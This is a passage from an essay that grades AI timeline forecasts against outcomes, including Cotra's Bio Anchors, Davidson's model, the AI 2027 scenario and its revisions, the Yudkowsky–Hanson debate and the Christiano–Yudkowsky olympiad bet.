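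|---|---|---|
| Cotra's expected rate | 3.6 | 22 |
| The same, with the algorithmic rate her main source had measured | 4.7 | 18 |
| The same, with the algorithmic rate Epoch AI found | 8.3 | 13 |
| Epoch AI's rates for both computation and algorithms | 10.7 | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the first row ends in 2042 and the last in 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow as spending and hardware neared their limits. Almost all of the ten-year difference comes from the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed a gain of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI found that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. She was much closer on chip prices and spending, which is impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centres.

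The algorithmic estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a famous 2012 network, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a broad task. Later research found that measured progress on easy and hard tasks can differ tenfold, and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, so her adjustment went the wrong way. Even the 16-month figure would have left the date about six years too late, as the second row of the table shows. She had written that, of her model's four main parts, she had "spent the least time thinking about" this one.

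The strange anchors affected the forecast date less than their critics expected. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the required computation moves the date by only about a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

All of this tests only the inputs to Cotra's forecast. Her median of 2050 can't be checked yet, because no AI has had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. People call it too late mostly because newer forecasts give earlier dates. If a transformative model arrives before 2030, that outcome will favour a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance over Bio Anchors, which gave it 8%, by a factor of about 6.

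### Davidson's model

Bio Anchors left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research before it could do everything. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this in a 2023 report. His central estimate was that AI able to do all mental work would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of it, weighted by economic value. Effective compute would grow that much in about seven years at 3.6-fold a year, or about four years at 10.7-fold, but in his model the partly capable AI shortens this time by helping with research. The median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

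When Crox reran the model with corrected inputs, it gave 2030. Replacing guesses with measurements explains only part of the change. Faster growth alone moved the central date in the model's interactive version from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from a guess that is much harder to check than the growth rate. Crox assumed that the best AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated from this how much further it had to go. That cut the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

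### How the critics did

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that a date for AI depends on the supply of computing power, how fast researchers' knowledge grows, and how much computation AI needs at a given level of knowledge. Only the supply of computing power makes a neat graph. He was right that the estimate of knowledge growth was weak. If better algorithms had only halved the computation needed every two or three years, techniques from 2006 could have matched any AI of 2021 with about fifty times the computation. This was very implausible, because in 2006 researchers could hardly train a network more than a few layers deep.

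He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, and that now looks right. He argued that researchers would look for methods that needed less computing power instead of waiting decades for brute force to become affordable. He expected one of those methods to replace present ones if AI took until 2040, but allowed that known methods might be enough if it came around 2025. Deep learning is still the dominant method, but Astral Codex Ten describes his argument for earlier dates, which covers both cases, as basically correct.

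One of Yudkowsky's more specific forecasts did worse. He mostly suspected that enlarging GPT-3's design to human scale would stop helping "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". GPT-4.5's modest gains and the importance of reasoning models since 2024 give this some support. But reasoning models are still large pretrained networks, and he counted even a substantially more efficient way of training such networks as part of deep learning. By that standard, reasoning models are an improvement within the existing approach. Cotra's model didn't measure this improvement because it counted only training computation.

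Yudkowsky's dialogue includes a good objection to his own position. If the biological estimate tells us nothing, how can he know that its date is too late? He concedes that the objection has some merit, but says that the estimate was uninformative and that a different model of his own gave earlier dates.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended Bio Anchors as an upper bound on the date. He argued that training one enormous model is an inefficient way to build AI, so a more efficient way would bring the date forward. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that much of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions the report never made. The calculation may well be right as an upper bound. But Cotra also gave 2050 as her median, which is a different claim from "probably no later than 2050", and readers mostly remembered the median.

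Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's whole model depended on Moore's law continuing. According to Astral Codex Ten, this hasn't mattered much, since AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. Nostalgebraist identified the most important error almost in passing, noting that the algorithmic estimate came from one study of image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the problem.

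In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought her range of dates was too narrow because she had used single values, rather than ranges, for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using a range for that rate would have put more probability on the years before 2030, even if she did not know the right value.

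### A scenario written in 2021

A compute model gives a date for one event, while a scenario describes the events leading up to it. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of a future he considered realistic. The table separates the scenario's claims about trends, dates and society.

| Year in the scenario | Claim | Kind | What happened |
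|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Laboratories tune large models to chat, and people find them fun but shallow | Trend and date | Right: ChatGPT came out that November |
| 2023 | Excitement becomes extreme, and investors fund many products that don't work yet | Social | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Date | Close, for models released by then |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips with export controls | Social | Right, but it began in 2022 |
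| 2024 | Excitement fades and the number of chatbot users grows more slowly | Social | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game *Diplomacy* as well as experts | Date | Reached about three years earlier |
| 2025 | Developers care less about size and more about letting models work longer before they answer | Trend | Right, from late 2024 |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work | Trend and date | Right, first in programming |
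| 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate territories | Social | Hard to grade, with little sign of it |

The claims about trends did best. The one about working longer is the most impressive, because in 2021 most discussion of progress in language models was about size, and the first reasoning models did not appear until three years later. The dates were good but not exact. Meta's program Cicero was playing *Diplomacy*, a game of negotiation, at a strong human level by November 2022. Kokotajlo expected the methods behind such a program to produce useful assistants within a year. He had the order right, but the assistants took about three years, and developers built them mainly by training chatbots further.

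His social predictions were less reliable. He expected the public to lose interest in 2024, after two years of excessive promises, as it had with driverless cars. But AI kept improving, and more people started using it. He had to forecast how people would react as well as how the technology would develop, and he had no trend to extend for people's reactions.

The scenario gave no probabilities, so nobody can score it properly. It is also famous partly because it did well, and hardly anyone today grades the scenarios that other people wrote for the same workshop. Still, Kokotajlo published all of it in advance, including the parts that turned out wrong, and an informed reader in 2021 would have doubted several of the claims that came true.

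### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a much more detailed scenario. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research later that year and becomes superintelligent around the end of the year. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was one of the co-authors, so the blog isn't a neutral source on whether early dates "match the current vibes".

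The title misled many readers about what the authors expected. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, or mode, but their median dates were later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028 and most of his co-authors' later still. The mode comes before the median whenever a distribution has a long tail of late dates, as Legg's 2011 forecast did. A scenario needs one storyline, and it is reasonable to set it in the most likely year, but an author who does so should expect the event to come later than it does in the story.

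The scenario's authors later graded their own predictions for 2025. Based on the result, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) suggests that real events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, a superhuman programmer arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028. A forecast that is "close to on track" can therefore still be a year late on this milestone, and the delay would grow with each later one.

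By then their forecasts had already moved later and then earlier. During 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms experts at nearly all mental work went from 2028 to about 2030. Some newspapers reported that the group had abandoned 2027, which overstated the change, since 2027 had not been his median at publication. In 2026 the dates moved earlier. The table shows the medians for two milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

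| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

### Dates from METR's time horizon

Much of the shift in April came from METR's time horizon. In March 2025 METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the trend flawed but the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate programming. The time horizon is closer to a measure of useful work than Cotra's operations are, and METR updates it when companies release new models.

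To get a date from the trend in time horizons, a forecaster needs the current horizon, the doubling time and the horizon at which the milestone would be reached. METR estimates the first two, but the third is a judgement, much like Cotra's choice among her anchors. In April Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three working years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

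A simplified calculation shows the effect of each change. It assumes that AI could do one-hour tasks at the required success rate in January 2026, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. Task length must then double 11 times to reach one working year and about 12.6 times to reach three. The last column assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| First doubling takes | Task length required | Date at a constant rate | Date if doublings get faster |
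|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | October 2031 | May 2029 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | January 2031 | Early 2029 |
| 4 months | 3 years | March 2030 | June 2028 |
| 4 months | 1 year | September 2029 | April 2028 |

If the doubling time stays constant, shortening it by six weeks brings the date forward by about a year and a half, roughly twice the effect of requiring one-year tasks instead of three-year tasks. The assumption that doublings get faster matters even more, and it is the hardest to test, because a few years of noisy data fit both a steady trend and a slightly accelerating one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, or 40 months if the first doubling takes four.

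The group's own model is more complex and includes AI's help with research, but the last column is fairly close to Kokotajlo's medians before and after the April revision. So the forecast that AI will take over programming in 2028 depends heavily on that acceleration.

Some of the April change may not reflect faster progress. One reason the group gave for the shorter doubling time was that METR had released a new version of its test with a steeper trend. By Costa's conversion, 5.5 months on the old version corresponds to about 4.6 on the new one, almost exactly Lifland's revised figure. If the new version only stretches the scale, the task length required for the milestone should have grown too, and the date should have stayed the same. The earlier date is justified if the new version measures long tasks more accurately. The group also had data from new models that continued the fast trend,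 so the change of test is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The November 2026 update

The largest revision was instead based on METR's estimate, in the autumn of 2026, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. The scenario in *AI 2027* reaches that level about five months later.

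Progress was therefore running at 65% of the scenario's pace in April but was ahead of the scenario in November, at least by this measure. The April figure came from grading the scenario's predictions for 2025, while the November comparison concerned how much AI was speeding up research inside one company. AI could easily be ahead of the scenario in one respect and behind it in another.

The 1.7 is also uncertain, because METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If the acceleration is split in the same way, by raising the speed-up to the power 0.8 (which turns 2 into about 1.7), AI's contribution could be anything from about 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end there would be much less reason to revise the dates.

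Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend AI's effect on research relative to a general index of its abilities | July to December 2027 |
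| Use only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

These results are fairly close together, but much of the evidence comes from one company, so they aren't five independent confirmations. The full model gave later dates when it also had to match a lower estimate for May 2026, because in many of the runs that matched only November's figure, AI's effect on research grew unusually fast.

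All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

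### Good updating or uninformative dates?

Revising a forecast is better than ignoring a year of new results, but a revision that someone could have predicted is a warning sign. As Yudkowsky remarks in his dialogue, if he knew that an argument would change his mind, he would have changed it already. A forecaster who uses evidence well should therefore be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, allowing for the size of each move.

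The forecasts in Cotra's framework do poorly on this test. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040. Davidson's model then moved the calculated date from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's version moved it to 2030. Different people made these revisions, and all three could have gone earlier by chance, but together they suggest that forecasters were too slow to accept how fast AI was improving. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the reaction to METR's report. He argues that many people should have revised their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace.

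*AI 2027* passes this test more easily, because its forecast moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. The April update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The changes are also small compared with the uncertainty in such a forecast. If an event is equally likely to happen in each year that it hasn't yet happened, and the median is three years away, there is a 25% chance it happens within about 15 months and a 75% chance it happens within six years. A new median one year earlier or two years later is still inside that range.

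However, their stated uncertainty was probably too narrow. Less than three months before the November update, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold that November. A forecaster who tracks dozens of quantities should expect a few such surprises, but this one concerned the process that most affects their dates. Hobbhahn had criticised Bio Anchors for the same kind of overconfidence.

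So the revisions look like honest updating, but the exact year in any one forecast carries little information. The evidence behind the 2026 forecasts is reasonably good for distinguishing "within about ten years" from "around 2050", but much worse for distinguishing 2027 from 2030. In the simplified calculation above, changing the doubling time by six weeks and switching between steady and faster doublings together move the date for one-year tasks by almost three years.

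The date in the November forecast is at least close. But if one forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 45%, the result will favour one of them by a factor of only about 1.3 or 1.4. Even that comparison requires agreement on whether the event happened, and the definition depends on whom a company would rather employ in a situation that may never arise. A deliberate slowdown would also leave the forecast untested, because it was conditional on there not being one.

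## 2021 to 2025: the dispute over undated predictions

Yudkowsky objected to Bio Anchors partly because he thinks people can know where AI is heading without knowing when it will get there. He expects someone to build AI far more capable than people, and expects it to kill everyone if its makers use anything like present methods. He has mostly refused to say when. His critics answer that a prediction without a date can never fail, so it shouldn't count toward a forecasting record.

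### Knowing the end but not the date

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that there will be no fire alarm for human-level AI. People often stay in a room filling with smoke if the others there seem calm, and an alarm gets them out mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He argued that nothing will do that for AI, because many experts will still consider it decades away when it is close. He cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers flew. He also cited Enrico Fermi, who gave a chain reaction in uranium about a 10% chance in 1939 and ran the first one in 1942.

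Yudkowsky concluded that an expert's intuition is weak evidence of how far off a technology is. He didn't conclude that AI was close. He picked examples that support his argument, but there are counterexamples. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, the largest group expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years, and they were right. Still, his argument gives a reason to discuss where AI is heading before discussing when it will get there, since people who wait for agreement on the date may start preparing too late.

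Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2021, in long exchanges with Christiano about whether AI would overtake people suddenly or gradually. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a gradual change would leave time to test AIs slightly below human level and to involve governments, while a sudden one would come with little warning. Both men expected AI to transform the world eventually, and both would have predicted the next few years by extending the same trends. They disagreed mainly about the final stage, so they had trouble finding anything to bet on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano writes that they also looked for claims Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days".

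In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate easy calls about the future from hard ones. For example, an ice cube in a cup of hot water will melt, although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. They treat the result of building superhuman AI with present methods as an easy call, and the date and the course of events as hard ones.

The ice melts whatever any one molecule does, and the argument about AI similarly depends on many paths leading to the same outcome. Suppose an outcome can happen in ten independent ways, each with a 30% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 97%, so a forecaster can be confident of the outcome without knowing which way it will happen or when. If all ten also depend on one assumption that has a 60% chance of being true, the total falls to 58%. If the ten are instead steps that must all happen,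 the chance is only 35%, even when each has a 90% chance.

The claim that someone will build AI as capable as people meets this condition fairly well. Building it is the stated goal of the leading AI companies, as MIRI's *The Problem* points out, so if one company or method fails, others will keep trying. The claim that such AI will kill everyone is less secure. There may be many ways for it to happen, but most of them assume that the AI's goals will differ badly from ours by default, so someone who doubts that assumption has reason to doubt most of them at once.

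Forecasts of doom also need to define "doom", and often they don't. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira gives his own estimate of the chance of doom as about 50% and that of Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, as less than 1%. Yet a reader of another discussion recalled Hanson giving human extinction about a 30% chance within a year of human-level AI. Both figures can be right if Hanson doesn't count every future in which machines replace people as doom. Yudkowsky would probably count most of them. Unless they agree on a definition, he and Hanson could each take the same events as proof that they were right.

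### Claims that cannot lose

Jotto999 (2022), a Metaculus user with forecasts on more than a thousand questions, made the opposing case in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Jotto999 asks readers to imagine a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, says that nobody can know when, and takes credit each time the market falls. According to Jotto999, a real track record needs enough clearly worded forecasts, written down in advance with probabilities.

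Yudkowsky had provoked this by mocking Metaculus. In April and May 2022, the site's median date for a weak form of general AI twice moved years earlier, the second time after DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could chat and play video games. Yudkowsky wrote of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken six years before. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had never entered his own forecast, though he could have made it as wide as he liked. Yudkowsky's stated reasons were that naming years harms clear thinking and people's mental health, and that his numbers might be worse than his intuitions. He acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050".

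In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky claimed the May shift as a successful prediction, because his April remark had implied that Metaculus would move again within three years. Another reader, Eli Tyre, replied that if it hadn't moved, everyone would have forgotten the remark. Such a success is also worth little because the median moves so much that anyone who predicts a movement will probably be right. A third reader, artifex, showed this by giving an 80% chance that the median would move five years earlier at some point in the next three years and an 85% chance that it would move five years later. Both predictions soon came true, as the median went from June 2036 to July 2043 between July and September 2022 and later came back to March 2038.

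The forecasters may not have been slow. One of them, David Johnston, explained that the question required a single system to handle both language and a game. He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine them. Gato removed that doubt, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that Gato only combined parts that researchers had already published and that Metaculus forecasters should have changed their dates sooner.

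Kokotajlo replied mainly that Jotto999 had overstated the charge. He said that Yudkowsky thought his own judgement about AI was better than that of Metaculus but had not claimed a better forecasting record, and that the same was true of himself. He considered it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over either of them. Jotto999 accepted the correction and changed "claimed" to "implied" in the post. It seems fair for people to hold an opinion without a record to back it, but not to ask strangers to believe it because of how well they have done before.

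Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, defended Yudkowsky more fully. He argued that believing Metaculus is wrong about one very hard question is an ordinary opinion and doesn't require being better at forecasting in general. He also thought that loose statements deserve a little weight. Yudkowsky had said "well before 2050" in December 2021, and the Metaculus median then moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger said he updated on this, but by less than he would have if Yudkowsky had given a full probability distribution.

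Metaculus's median forecast was 2052, so it gave roughly even odds of AI arriving before 2050. If AI does arrive by then, even someone who had been certain of it would have given it only about twice the probability that Metaculus did, and Yudkowsky hadn't claimed to be certain. It hasn't happened so far. Other people have changed their minds, which is some evidence that he was right but doesn't resolve the forecast.

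Bensinger argued more broadly that people can't rely on scored forecasts alone, because nearly everything anyone knows comes from asking how well a theory fits what has already happened. A rule that admits only registered predictions would discard all that knowledge. He also explained why Yudkowsky might decline to be tested on ordinary AI milestones. If the last steps to human-level AI don't resemble the earlier ones, skill at predicting the earlier ones may not carry over. Jotto999 replied that perhaps nobody can forecast thirty years ahead, but a person who has shown good calibration over three years surely has a better chance than one who has never tried.

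I think the best solution was Bensinger's proposal to list about fifty tasks and see how well anyone could predict AI's performance on them over five years. Yudkowsky should expect more frequent sudden jumps than Christiano, and worse forecasts from everyone. This would test Yudkowsky's view without requiring him to name a year.

Christiano agreed with much of the criticism. He argued that saying a forecasting method doesn't work means little unless the critic names a better one and tests both. He recalled correctly expecting in 2013 that programs would beat the best Go players within a few years. He also recalled giving at least a 25% chance, inside OpenAI, that language models would improve with size as much as they did. But he added that others had no reason to find these forecasts convincing, since he hadn't published them.

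Anecdotes about Yudkowsky's bets and investments neither strengthened nor weakened his case. One reader remembered that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. Another found two of his bets in a public registry, and he had lost both. He had also bet the economist Bryan Caplan $100, at even odds, that the world would end by 2030. That prediction has a date, but the odds are little evidence of his confidence, because money would be useless to him if he won.

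### The 2008 debate in hindsight

Yudkowsky did point to one record, claiming that he had done better than Hanson in their blog debate of late 2008. They had argued over whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind within weeks or hours, which they called "foom". The debate is a good test for both sides of the later dispute because the two men wrote hundreds of pages in advance but gave few dates or probabilities.

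*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of posts, starts with an older example. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools in order to build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it never raced ahead of the rest of the world, and it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community as well as a few big ones, and he saw no reason for AI to be different.

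Hanson's clearest mistake concerned Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that staff had been typing in by hand since the 1980s. He expected AIs to be able to draw on Cyc long before they could learn from "random human writings", since Cyc was tidier. Instead, language models learned from ordinary human writing, and none of them needed Cyc. Yudkowsky had dismissed the database at the time. He argued that if someone replaced every English word in it with a random string, almost nothing would be left that the program could be said to know. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

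Hanson's long-range estimate also looks bad. He had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in twenty years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, said 5%, which at a constant pace means 400 years in total. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten random puzzles of the kind Mitchell had worked on, and by his count it got nine right.

Yudkowsky's worst forecast was about who would build advanced AI. He thought that a small team with the right ideas could do it in a basement, and he guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Christiano argued that by 2022 AI projects cost billions and were still growing, and that nine people taking over the world looked even less likely than in 2008. Oliver Habryka replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Christiano thought even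 fewer had worked on the models, but pointed out that neither came close to taking over the world. Ten months later, another reader counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka said he had moved away from his earlier view.

Yudkowsky's claim that a small team *could* suffice is still unresolved, but a reader who relied on it would have been poorly prepared for the years after 2012, when developers kept multiplying the computation they used.

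*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviews the debate claim by claim. For each claim, the reviewer judges whose view would have left a believer less surprised by the following fifteen years. The table gives the verdicts and readers' objections.

| Question in the debate | Whose view did better | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | None of substance |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, slightly | Both gave very wide ranges |
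| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson | Developers mostly train each new model from scratch |
| Do improvements to one AI carry over to others? | Hanson | Yudkowsky may have meant something else |
| Does progress need vast computing power? | Hanson | Nobody could have used it without the right algorithms |
| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson | Depends on which AI one looks at |
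| Will a few big insights be enough? | Unclear | Depends on what counts as an insight |

The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall. Christiano, who had covered much of the same material a year earlier, thought Yudkowsky's view was better overall. The two agree on many of the individual results, including Cyc and the importance of computing power, and differ mostly in how much weight to give each one. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had said in 2008 which claims mattered most.

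The verdict on the question about human knowledge can depend heavily on when someone asks. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky said that events fit his view much better than Hanson's. By 2023 the most capable general system was GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, so the reviewer leaned towards Hanson. Reasoning models have since made the answer less clear, giving both views some support, because they start from human writing and then improve by practising on problems.

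Forecasters can also misremember what they argued. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing in the debate that people can design cars without having a part of the brain devoted to it, which he took as a hint that one simple system might learn many skills. The reviewer searched the text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky did argue that human-level AI would be able to work across many fields, but that isn't a claim about how simple its design would be. After GPT-3, he could easily have come to remember the first claim as the second.

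One reader concluded that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true after its time has passed. That judgment is too harsh on the claim about Cyc, which has a clear answer, but it fits the rest of the table rather well. Forecasters can build a track record with undated claims, but only if they specify what would come first, or what would never happen, in terms that both sides accept beforehand.

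### The olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one dated prediction they disagreed about, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. The two men discussed the chance of an AI winning gold in November 2021, and Christiano published the terms in February 2022. An AI built before the contest had to reach the gold standard, under the usual time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

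They took the idea from an existing challenge that also required the AI's developers to publish its code before the contest. Yudkowsky dropped that condition because he was forecasting what AI could do, not what its developers would publish. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He defined this as problem 6, or problem 3 in two specified cases, so that nobody could choose it after seeing the results.

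Before the 2025 contest, Christiano filled gaps in these terms in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a betting market on the forecast. The AI could write proofs in ordinary language or in computer code, but only complete solutions counted. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or submit the best of a hundred full attempts. The original discussion had mentioned both "before the 2025 olympiad" and "by the end of 2025" as deadlines. For the later deadline, Christiano thought he would have said 10% instead of 8%.

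Before that, AI had come closest in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, a silver medal. Christiano had said in advance that silver would not count, because he thought it much more likely than gold. The systems solved problem 6 that year, but one of his exceptions made problem 3 count as the hardest, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The systems failed to solve problem 3.

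In July 2025 models from two companies reached gold-medal scores at the International Math Olympiad within days of each other. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model worked under the same rules as the students, without tools or internet access. *Google DeepMind's Gemini achieves gold medal at Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that the olympiad's president confirmed Google's score of 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that OpenAI's model had the same score and that both models solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. Christiano accepted that he had lost. The outcome to which he had given a 4% chance did not happen, because neither model solved problem 6, the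 hardest under his rule.

Christiano had also calculated beforehand how strongly each result would favour one forecaster over the other. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold medal favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, or one *bit* (log₂ of 16/8). If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 92/84, about an eighth of a bit. Christiano came to think that readers should change their trust in the two men by less than this, because neither had spent long on the question.

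Yudkowsky won, but he did not forecast the event well. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, where lower is better and anyone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. A commenter on the original post who estimated 30% beat Yudkowsky by nearly the same factor as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above Yudkowsky's 16%, so his win may reflect Christiano's unusual doubts more than any special insight of his own.

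A single forecast like this was unlikely to provide much evidence. If the true chance was 16%, the expected evidence in Yudkowsky's favour was only about a twentieth of a bit, because most of the time the event would not have happened and Christiano would have gained a little. It would take around twenty such independent forecasts to expect one full bit. Christiano wanted a larger set but found even one forecast hard to arrange. He mentioned that a public mistake hurts a forecaster more than a success helps, and that the other side naturally picks the subject on which the forecaster is most likely to be wrong.

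He did commit to changing his mind about the larger questions. In 2022 he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Those changes multiply the odds by 2 and about 2.3, so he considered a gold medal roughly twice as likely if each prediction was true as if it was false. Few people in the dispute were as specific about what would change their minds. But he also called the forecast mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little bearing on whether progress is smooth, because there was hardly any trend in AI mathematics to extend and companies had invested little in it.

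How AI won gold may be more informative than when. Christiano had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem-proving program would get lucky in a year with easy problems and a low threshold for gold. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics. Language models writing ordinary prose solved five of the six problems, and the one they failed to solve was in combinatorics. Christiano was wrong about the kind of system and partly right about which problems would be difficult for it, but he had given probabilities only for winning gold and for solving the hardest problem.

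## 2021 to 2026: contests and panels with closing dates

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding even one question on which to test their views. Contest organisers avoid that problem by writing a list of questions, giving each a closing date, and asking many people for probabilities. They also keep every answer, so nobody can cite only the forecasts that came true.

### Steinhardt's contest

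In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people competed on the forecasting platform Hypermind for prizes of $5,000 per benchmark. The table shows their central forecasts for the first deadline.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
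|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with pictures altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

MATH consists of problems from contests for the best American high-school students. The top model scored about 7% on it in 2021. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper contribute to, the forecasters thought a score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely. Google's model Minerva then scored 50.3%. The forecasters had expected AI to reach about that level in 2025, but the best models that year got over 97% on a sample of the problems. The MMLU result also fell outside their 90% range. AI did worse than they expected only on the altered pictures.

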